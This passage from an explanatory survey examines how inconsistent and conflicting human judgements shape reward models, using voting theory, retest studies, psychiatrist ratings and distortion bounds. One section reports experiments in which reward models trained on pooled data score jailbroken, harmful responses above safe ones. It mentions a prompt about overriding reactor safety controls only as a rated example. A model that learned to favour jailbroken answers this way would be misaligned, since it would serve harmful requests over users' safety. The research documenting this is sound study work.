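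*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) retested people's pairwise comparisons. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. In each pair, only one response drew on personal details about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response 51 times, or 68%. If random slips alone explained the changed choices, each answer would be wrong 20% of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$.

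People kept 34 of the 46 preferences they had called strong (74%) and 17 of the 29 they had called slight (59%). The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few cases it could be chance. The overall figure of 68% is uncertain by at least 11 points either way, and a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as a change. But these people were judging answers to their own questions, so unfamiliar subject matter doesn't explain why they changed their minds.

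Other judgements are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reversed order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original. But different annotators gave overall similarity ratings more than one point apart in 22% of comparisons. One point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, and the annotators were rating similarity, not preference, but the pattern suggests that people can be consistent with themselves while disagreeing with one another.

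Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, because more widely used datasets rarely contain repeated judgements of similar material by the same person. In PRISM, described in Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues' *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), participants wrote their own prompts, saw replies from up to four models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 100.

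Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of closely matching items rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. In an appendix, they used a much larger pool of about 44,000 PRISM pairs and found that 55% were inconsistent, so the result depends heavily on which pairs are included.

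These shares probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. In about half of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs, the prompts matched but the replies differed, and different replies can deserve different ratings. The 673 pairs in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. Under the appendix's classification, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" evaluators gave ratings that differed in the direction the researchers expected.

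The cleanest evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave clearly different ratings to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example | Ratings by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
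| Task confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a claim about people who lead insurrections | 63 and 85 |

It is hard to think of a preference that would explain the three ratings of the greeting. A slider without numbers makes it difficult to repeat a score exactly, but that would not account for a difference of 90 points. The person may not have been paying attention, or may have rated the greeting against whatever other replies were on the screen at the time.

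The sample is small, at 44 cases, and each case is a pair of ratings, so the greeting alone could account for three of them. The sorting also relied on the researchers' judgement about whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about each item, which helps to explain why all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in the "no real preference" group. Only four cases involved contested values, so this is weak evidence about the value-laden judgements that worry Ghafouri and colleagues most. Because the sample included only inconsistent ratings, the 57% in the largest group is a share of the inconsistencies, not of all ratings.

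### Wording, leniency and the labels that flip

PluriHarms can be used to test whether wording affects ratings, because three of the seven pairs of prompts make essentially the same request in different words. Of 281 pairs of ratings, 71% differed by no more than 15 points and 17% differed by more than 30. One evaluator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate the boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

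Averaging over many people removes some of these effects but not others. The two reactor prompts had average harm ratings of 80 and 65, a gap that a larger sample would not have closed. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in software averaged 48 and 49, even though 22% of evaluators rated them more than 30 points apart, because the differences in each direction cancelled out. The wordings may not be equivalent. A single researcher judged that they were, and one of the software prompts asks for "detailed steps" while the other rules out exploiting the weaknesses.

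Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent evaluators are more lenient. Here they measure inconsistency differently. They sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculate for each evaluator $a$ and theme $t$

$$\text{inconsistency ratio}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{variance expected in a random set of } a\text{'s ratings of the same size}}$$

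Evaluators with higher average ratios gave lower harm ratings (correlation −0.65). Those below the median ratio rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than those above it did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency shifts harm labels in a particular direction. If so, it can't be treated as random noise.

But the ratio compares ratings of different prompts, and prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity. Suppose a theme contains five prompts of rising severity. One evaluator rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which gives a high variance and an average of 50. Another rates all five at 90, which gives a variance of zero. The first evaluator, who is more lenient, looks inconsistent by this measure, but they may be drawing finer distinctions and might give the same ratings next week. This could explain at least part of the link with leniency.

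Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out highly inconsistent evaluators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They tested this by repeatedly drawing five evaluators per prompt and taking a majority vote on whether the prompt's harm rating passed 50. Their appendix gives smaller counts. Using only the more consistent half of the evaluators flipped 17 labels, or 11% of the 150 prompts, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11 labels. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of 150, which may be where the 18.6% figure comes from.

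The choice of evaluators clearly affects some labels, but inconsistency may not be the reason, because the label on a prompt with ratings close to 50 could flip when any half of the evaluators drops out. A comparison with random halves would help to settle this. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They found that age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't avoid it by recruiting different kinds of people.

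### Could a better noise model absorb the problem?

Ghafouri and colleagues say the strongest objection to their argument is that existing statistical tools can already handle inconsistent answers. Liu and colleagues describe one such tool, which adds a reliability parameter for each annotator to the Bradley-Terry model, so that an unreliable annotator's choices affect the estimated scores less than a reliable annotator's. Liu and colleagues note that this single number has to cover every context, which is a limitation because a person may answer almost at random about greetings and very firmly about abortion. The parameter also cannot represent someone who consistently prefers the response that most people reject.

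More elaborate models can add terms for each item as well as each person. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this but reply that different kinds of answer need different treatment. They would drop answers with no preference behind them, ask a better question when the answer depends on the wording, and keep genuine preferences.

A complex enough model could probably fit all the patterns described so far. But estimating its terms requires data in which the same people answer the same question more than once and see more than one wording of it, and most preference datasets have neither. Even with a perfect estimate of how an evaluator differs from the rest, the developer would still have to decide whether the difference should count.

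### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Choosing experts and training them together should reduce both carelessness and misunderstanding. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in mental health. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four AI models to invented users with problems such as depression, psychosis and eating disorders. They used a shared rubric of eight five-point scales, including empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm, which they had practised using in a 90-minute session. They didn't know which model had written each response.

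Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. It is 1 if the raters agree perfectly, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor. The eight scales scored between 0.087 and 0.295. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to 0.223–0.556.

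Reliability was lowest for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clearly a response conveyed the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 and averaged 2.13, while Expert A averaged 3.82. In later interviews, Expert C explained that a response earned a high score only if it reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

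In interviews, the experts also differed more broadly in outlook. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, and was fairly generous to responses that passed this test. Expert B asked whether the user would go on to seek help, and regarded a safe but cold reply as a failure. Expert C stressed that a response suited to one cultural community could be completely wrong for another. All three positions are recognisable within psychiatry, and an average of the experts' ratings may not match what any of them thinks.

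Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes can be fatal. The average deviation between raters was 0.598 points for responses at risk of supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for responses about ADHD. It was marginally higher still, at 0.602, for responses at risk of reinforcing hallucinations. The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be chance, but it is only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The experts' poor agreement on every kind of response, including the most dangerous, matters more in practice.

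Evaluators who disagree on ratings may still agree on comparisons. If Expert C scores every response two points below Expert A, they disagree on every rating but prefer the same response in any pair. Expert C's near-constant score of 2 for boundaries would mostly produce ties. Some of the disagreement would therefore disappear in the pairwise comparisons that RLHF usually uses, although the study didn't measure how much.

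The boundaries scale also shows how differences in interpretation can overlap with differences in values. With a more precise rubric, the psychiatrists would presumably agree on whether a response states that it comes from an AI, but they would still disagree about whether a good response has to.

The three raters disagreed despite certification, a detailed rubric and joint training, so these do not guarantee agreement. But with only three raters, all trained in the United States, the study can't show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists or how much another three would disagree. Only one rater held each outlook, so the study also can't separate an outlook's influence from that person's other habits. Collecting ratings on more responses would not solve this, because the missing information is about other psychiatrists. Each rater also scored every response only once, so we don't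 know how consistent their own ratings would have been. The interviews make principled disagreement a convincing explanation for the differences on the boundaries scale, where Expert C applied one clear rule. On the other scales, some of the variation may be instability in each rater's own judgements.

### Disagreement across larger groups

Larger studies fill some of these gaps. Kirk and colleagues encouraged PRISM's 1,500 participants to raise controversial subjects. When they compared the dataset's 21 models using the American sample, even the most popular had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among four models, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Preferences still differed when several people asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists.

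In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) also kept the responses fixed. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose between a model's default answer and three responses the researchers had selected to express opposing values or a balance between them. For example, a person struggling with a loss could receive either religious or secular comfort. People's choices clustered around the balanced position, but every country had substantial numbers on each side. An evaluator's country is therefore a poor guide to what they want.

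The researchers chose responses that would divide people, so the survey shows that the differences exist but not how often ordinary outputs bring them out. High agreement between evaluators may also mean only that the options all leaned the same way, leaving people with opposing values nothing to disagree about. When the team sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, the set included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four responses representing diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

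The same team used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least 10 people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a particular question.

Everyday disagreements often have less to do with deep values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses, MultiPref and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving out pairs that everyone considered tied or nearly so. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, sometimes more than one per pair:

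| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one valid interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How much expertise the response assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

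The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and that errors cause only a minority of it. Their samples were small, and they agreed only moderately with each other about the causes. They also inferred the causes by reading the responses, without retesting the annotators. When one response is long and the other short, a split vote could mean that some people reliably prefer long answers, or that nobody cares much and everyone guessed.

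In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when they included combinations of traits. The figures are low partly because the prompts ranged from harmless to clearly dangerous, and most of the variation was between prompts. The remaining disagreement is not necessarily noise, because two people of the same age, education and politics can hold different views for years.

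### Telling the sources apart

No single test identifies all four sources. A useful procedure starts with the cheapest explanation and asks what disagreement is left once it has been dealt with:

| Source | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Failures on check items, such as two identical responses or a reply that only repeats the prompt | Discard the affected answers, allow more time or simplify the task |
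| No real preference | Different answers to the same item after a delay, from people who pass the check items | Offer a "no preference" option, give unstable answers less weight and stop asking about greetings |
| Different readings | Stable answers from people who explain the criterion differently | Define the word, or ask separately about accuracy, completeness and tone |
| Different values | Stable answers that survive a change of wording, a change of order and a shared definition | Keep the dissenting labels, record who gave them and decide whose preferences the model should follow |

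If an evaluator's answer stays the same after a delay but changes with the wording of the question, the evaluator is probably constructing a preference on the spot, and the developer should improve the question before collecting more answers. The best way to identify different readings is to ask people what they meant. Community Alignment's annotators gave written reasons for 44% of their comparisons. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their general approach before they start rating, so that developers can store each rating with the outlook behind it. They also recommend sending the most disputed kinds of case to a human once the system is in use.

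Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a basic retest would add 5–10% to the cost of annotation. In their example, 500 repeated judgements at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Expert comparisons cost far more, at an estimated $86 each in GDPval, so repeating 5% of 30,000 would cost about $129,000.

They recommend 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. That is too few repeats to judge most individuals fairly. With 20 repeats, someone whose true self-agreement is 73% could score anywhere from 55% to 90%. Pooling 20 repeats from each of 100 annotators gives the group's self-agreement to within roughly two percentage points, so a small retest is more useful for assessing a dataset than for deciding which annotators to drop.

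## How a single reward settles disagreement

Suppose a developer has retested the evaluators, clarified the question and discarded careless answers. The evaluators who still disagree want different things. Fitting one reward to their comparisons amounts to holding an election among the responses. The comparisons are the votes, and the Bradley-Terry loss determines the voting rule.

### The voting rule in the loss

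The rule takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in 18th-century France. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn evaluator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. For a given prompt, let $p(y,z)$ be the share of evaluators who prefer response $y$ to response $z$, with a tie counting as half. If the compared responses come from a distribution $D$, such as the output of the starting policy, then

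$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\,p(y,z)\,\big]$$

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey research that applies the theory of voting to AI training. Their starting point is a theorem about an idealised case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score, independently of the others. In that case, the scores that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss rank the responses exactly by Borda score. The proof has three steps:

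1. Take a pair whose scores differ by $d$, where a share $p$ of evaluators prefer the first response. The average loss is $-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$, and its slope in $d$ is $\sigma(d)-p$, the predicted share minus the actual share.
2. At the minimum, a small change to one response's score can't reduce the total loss. The slopes must therefore average zero across that response's opponents, which gives $\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$. In other words, the predicted average win rate of each response equals its actual one.
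3. The right-hand side is the same function of $r(y)$ for every response, and it rises as $r(y)$ rises. So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Sometimes no finite scores minimise the loss, as with a single unanimous comparison. Adding a small penalty on large scores ensures that finite scores do, and these scores still follow the Borda ranking.

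The result is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Lester Ford did so again in 1957. All four assumed that the Bradley-Terry model correctly described the preferences. Anderson and colleagues published the closest earlier version of the full theorem in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated it for RLHF. They apply it to any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as an evaluator's identity or the instructions they received.

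### Three replies to a bereaved user

Suppose a user writes that their father has died. Reply A offers religious comfort, reply B is warm but doesn't mention religion, and reply C only lists bereavement services. Sixty percent of evaluators rank the replies A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

A beats each of its rivals with 60% of the vote. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner, and many think it should always win. But B receives the highest reward because it has the highest Borda score. A's score is (0.60 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.60. B gets 40% of the vote against A and 100% against C, so its score is (0.40 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.70. C gets 40% against A and 0% against B, so its score is 0.20.

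Solving the equations in step 2 puts B's reward 0.31 above A's, and A's 1.24 above C's. These scores imply the following predictions:

| Comparison | Evaluators who prefer the first reply | Share predicted from the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is wrong by 18 percentage points, although each reply's average win rate is exactly right. For A against B, the predicted winner is also wrong.

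B wins because Borda scores a response by how many alternatives it beats, and nobody ranks B last. A loses both comparisons among the 40% who rank it last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority. Critics of Borda object that it gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

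If C had never been sampled, A would have beaten B by 60% to 40% and received the higher reward. Everyone prefers B to C, yet including C changes which of A and B wins. By Borda score, B wins if C makes up more than 20% of the sampled replies, and A wins if C makes up less. A developer could therefore reverse the result by changing how often the starting policy writes unhelpful replies, even if the evaluators and their opinions stayed the same.

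In an ordinary election, officials publish the list of candidates and voters can object to it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that RLHF has no fixed list, because the number of possible outputs is vast and the model changes as developers collect data. Each round of comparisons may therefore use different outputs from the last.

### When developers keep only the majority vote

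Developers often ask several people to compare the same pair of responses and keep only the majority's answer, treating the minority as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects do this. Keeping only the majority's answer changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Here A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A gets the highest reward. A would still win if C were sampled more often, because A beats both B and C.

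The Copeland rule has its own drawback. It counts a 51% majority the same as a unanimous vote, so the labels no longer show that 40% of evaluators ranked A last.

In practice, a panel has only a few members, and its majority may differ from the population's. Suppose a fresh panel judges each comparison. With three members, A beats B about 65% of the time, but B still has the higher Borda score after the majority vote (0.68 against A's 0.65). With five members, A beats B about 68% of the time and has the higher Borda score (0.68 against B's 0.66). The choice between three and five annotators per pair can therefore determine which reply the policy learns. With one annotator per pair, as for most of InstructGPT's comparisons, there is no majority vote, so the Borda result applies.

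### The same answer in several wordings

Borda scores also change when the data contain several versions of one answer. In the earlier example with individual labels and replies A, B and C, we can add paraphrases of A that evaluators like exactly as much as the original. If all versions are sampled equally often, A and B tie when there are three versions of A, and A scores highest when there are four. The paraphrases add no information about anyone's preferences, but A gains on B because comparisons with C become rarer, and B's score depended on its easy wins against C.

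Language models produce such near-duplicates naturally. If a developer samples many replies to one prompt, most of them may express a few basic answers in different words. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose a test of a training method's robustness to near-duplicates. Adding a response very similar to an existing one should barely change the existing rewards, and the two similar responses should get nearly the same reward. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit fails this test even when the data accurately reflect the population's preferences.

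Their remedy gives less weight to responses in crowded regions. A developer represents each response as a point in space, usually with an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. A response's weight $w(y)$ is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. A comparison between responses $y$ and $z$ counts in proportion to $w(y)\,w(z)$.

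Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with responses at three corners of a square, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response beside it reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Together they have 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone, and the other two weights barely change. The researchers prove that this weighted fit passes their test if similar responses get similar ratings from every evaluator.

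They also tried both methods on a prompt that asked a model to describe Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. A neural network trained in the standard way gave romance the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-copies to the data, art came first. The weighted version gave roughly the same rewards with and without the near-copies. This shows the effect can occur in a trained network, but the annotators were simulated and the researchers added the duplicates themselves. They draw no conclusion about how often duplicates distort real datasets.

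The weighting also depends on how similarity is defined. "Take this drug with alcohol" and "Don't take this drug with alcohol" share most of their words, and an embedding that placed them close together would make them share a weight. A strange response in an empty region would get a large weight, whether or not comparisons with it matter. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the method replaces the problem of finding duplicates with that of deciding which responses are close.

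### A unanimous preference reversed

When every response can have its own score, the Bradley-Terry fit at least respects unanimity. If everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response does at least as well against every rival, so it has the higher Borda score and the fit ranks it higher. But a real reward model has to score responses outside its training data. It does this with a limited set of parameters shared by all responses, so correcting one score also changes others.

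*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple case in which each response has a fixed list of features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. This resembles training only the last layer of a language model. The paper proves that fitting the weights with the Bradley-Terry loss, or any of a broad class of similar losses, can give one response a lower reward than another even when every evaluator prefers the first. It can also contradict the majority's ranking even when some choice of weights would reproduce that ranking exactly.

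Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the cause with an example that needs only one evaluator, so that every preference is unanimous. The numbers here are a version of theirs. The evaluator's value for a response is half its first feature plus all of its second. The developer fits two weights whose squares must add up to 1:

| Response | Features | Evaluator's value | Fitted reward |
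|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Q | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| R | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The evaluator prefers Q to R, but the fitted reward puts R ahead. Weights in the evaluator's proportions would rank all three correctly, with a total loss of 1.68. The fitted weights, about 1.00 and 0.06, reduce the loss to 1.34 by widening the gaps between P and the other two, which differ from P a lot in the first feature. Ranking Q above R would reduce the loss very little because their features are almost the same. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget, most of which goes to comparisons that are common or involve large differences.

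Disagreement among evaluators can limit a reward model's weights even without an explicit constraint. If some evaluators prefer P to R and others prefer R to P, a large reward gap in either direction increases the loss, so training keeps the weights small. As a result, disagreement about one set of responses can make the model reverse a preference that all the evaluators share about another set.

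Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks of any fixed width whose parameters are suitably limited. For each model size, they construct a dataset on which unanimity fails. Their construction for polynomials uses 8 responses at degree 2 and 112 at degree 10. Because the dataset is chosen to suit the model size, the proof doesn't imply that a large reward model will often reverse unanimous preferences in ordinary data.

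Taking majority votes first doesn't solve the problem for linear rewards either. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule using only majority results must sometimes violate unanimity if the final ranking has to come from a linear reward. Their alternative fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the remaining response with the highest Copeland score that some linear reward can put there without reversing a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy propose keeping the usual loss and changing the data instead. They show that a linear reward respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the compared responses are always equally far apart, although it can still contradict majorities. Real data won't meet those conditions exactly, but a developer could get closer by choosing which pairs to compare.

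This failure is rare with thousands of users, because they seldom all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response could then get a higher reward than another despite being both less helpful and more toxic.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured how often such reversals occur with real people. They used data from the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for groups discussing public questions. In each of its 2,710 elections, five people ranked four AI-written statements. The researchers repeatedly sampled 500 elections, represented each statement by 768 fixed features and fitted a linear reward. The Bradley-Terry fit reversed 2.2% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. A method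 designed to avoid reversals reduced these figures to 0.4% and 1.7%, so the features allowed a much better ranking.

The 2.2% figure is clearer evidence that limited parameters cause harm, because an unrestricted fit would have reversed no unanimous preferences. Part of the 22.7% may come from Borda overruling majorities, as it did with the bereaved user. Both figures describe the elections used for fitting, and developers of large reward models usually train the features as well, so the rates for those models could be quite different.

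### How training magnifies a small gap

How much the ranking of A, B and C matters to users depends on the drift penalty $\beta$. If the starting policy gives the three replies equal probability, the exact solution of the training objective gives these results:

| $\beta$ | Religious comfort (A) | Secular comfort (B) | List of services (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 95% | almost 0% |
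| 0.05 | 0.2% | 99.8% | almost 0% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, reply A, which 60% of evaluators like best, appears only 5% of the time. If the developer removed C before fitting the reward, A would appear 98% of the time. Including C therefore changes which reply the trained policy usually writes, even though the policy almost never writes C itself.

Halpern and colleagues use the term preference collapse for when a policy concentrates its output on a few high-scoring responses. This amplifies majority views. Collapse can happen even when the reward accurately reflects the split in preferences, because strong training almost eliminates the less popular response. A higher $\beta$ preserves more variety, but it also preserves more of the starting policy's bad answers, because the same penalty applies to every change.

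### Evidence from trained reward models

The theorems about Borda, Copeland and near-duplicates assume that each response's score can be set independently and that preference shares are accurate for every pair. Real datasets are far from providing such accurate shares. The unanimity theorems allow for limited parameters, but they rely on constructed datasets. The figures for preference collapse come from an exact solution that real training only approximates.

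Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the Borda theorem on artificial data in which the options were numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own value, while a higher one was worth either twice its value or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss. The high options were worth the most on average, but the fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores. Those were much lower for an option such as 0.9 than for 0.75, because half the time 0.9 lost to every option under 0.8.

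They also trained language-model reward models on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, separately and together. They then scored pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into answering a harmful request. One response in each pair was safe and the other answered the harmful request.

| Comparisons used for training | Jailbroken response scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
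|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model trained on both sets had no input showing which question an evaluator had answered, so it had to combine the two standards into one score. It preferred the jailbroken response about seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness alone. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers, so using it alone would not have solved the problem.

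This is good evidence that pooling different standards changes what a real reward model favours. It is weaker evidence for Borda in particular, since other ways of averaging the two standards could give a similar result. The researchers measured only the scores and didn't train a chatbot on them.

### Is Borda good enough?

A developer could reasonably answer that every voting rule has faults and that Borda's are tolerable. Borda respects unanimity when the reward model is flexible enough, and it tends to choose answers that most people can accept. Many people would think reply B is the right choice for a grieving stranger whose religion is unknown. If they are right, Borda's choice was correct and the Condorcet winner is the wrong standard.

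The developer could add that people agree about most everyday answers. When all evaluators rank the responses the same way, Borda, Copeland and any other sensible rule give the same result. This is a fair point, although disagreement was not rare in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. Much of it was about length and layout, where a compromise does little harm, as when someone who wanted three paragraphs gets four.

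The defence is weaker where a minority strongly rejects what the majority wants, because Borda can then overrule even a large majority. In the bereavement example, A wins once more than two-thirds of evaluators put it first. But suppose there are ten replies, sampled equally often, and the majority ranks A first and B second while the minority ranks B first and A last. A then needs more than 90% support to win. The more alternatives the minority prefers to A, the larger the majority that B can defeat. This may be welcome protection for the minority, but its strength depends on how many other replies happened to be in the data, which is a poor basis for setting it.

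Borda also gives evaluators a reason to lie. In the three-reply example, supporters of A could claim to prefer C to B. If just over a third of them did so, B's Borda score would fall below 0.60 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators could influence a model this way. Hired annotators who see random pairs probably have little reason to try, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might.

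The best mathematical argument for Borda is another theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues. Suppose each evaluator's value for a response is the population's average value plus a random deviation, and the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Under mild further conditions, the Bradley-Terry fit then ranks responses by their average value to the population, which is what many developers want. The assumption is plausible for minor differences in taste, but it fails when a reply matters a great deal to some people and little to everyone else. Developers may not be able to identify those replies from the comparisons alone.

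## Why comparisons do not show how strongly people care

Suppose a user asks for help losing weight. Reply Y sets a daily calorie target, and reply Z suggests changes to meals and exercise without giving numbers. Most people find Y slightly more useful, but some people who have had an eating disorder find it harmful. A comparison records which reply each person chose, but not how much the choice mattered to them. A developer who wants the reply with the greatest average benefit may therefore pick the wrong one, however many comparisons they collect.

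### The same win rate from different populations

Suppose each evaluator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with their own rewards, and the difference between two replies' rewards measures how much better one is than the other for that person.

| Evaluators | Share | Chance of choosing Y | Reward of Y minus reward of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly prefer Y | 90% | 60% | +0.405 |
| Strongly prefer Z | 10% | 1% | −4.595 |
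| Everyone | 100% | 54.1% | −0.095 on average |

Y wins 54.1% of comparisons, but Z is better on average. A standard reward model trained on these comparisons would score Y 0.164 higher than Z.

Collecting more comparisons would only make the 54.1% estimate more precise. A population in which everybody prefers Y by 0.164 would produce the same data, so the developer cannot tell from the data which population they are dealing with.

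Halpern and colleagues trace the problem to the curve that turns reward differences into choices. If it were a straight line, the average choice would reveal the average difference. But the logistic curve flattens at both ends, so making a strong preference stronger barely changes the choices. If the 10% disliked Y more than twice as much, with a difference of −10, their chance of choosing it would fall from 1% to 0.005%. Y would still win 54.0% of comparisons, but the average difference would drop from −0.095 to −0.635.

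### How much benefit a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss with a concept from voting theory called distortion:

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}}\; \frac{\text{average reward of the best possible policy}}{\text{average reward of the policy the method learns}}$$

A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best policy, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 5 means that, for some population, the best policy would give people five times as much reward on average as the policy the method finds.

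Gölz and colleagues assume that each person's reward for a response lies between 0 and 1, and that person $i$ prefers response $y$ to response $z$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta\,(r_i(y)-r_i(z))\big)$. The parameter $\eta$ measures how strongly choices depend on differences in reward. When it is close to 0, people choose almost at random. When it is large, even a small difference in reward makes the choice nearly certain, so a large difference produces nearly the same choices as a small one.

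They prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$K(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

For standard RLHF without the drift penalty, they prove that distortion is at most $K(\eta)^2$.

| $\eta$ | Chance of choosing a perfect response over a worthless one | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF without the drift penalty |
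|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

RLHF's true worst case may be better than the last column suggests. Gölz and colleagues show that, for large $\eta$, it is at least about $\eta$, twice the lowest worst case any method can achieve. A method that trains on comparisons without a reward score reaches that minimum.

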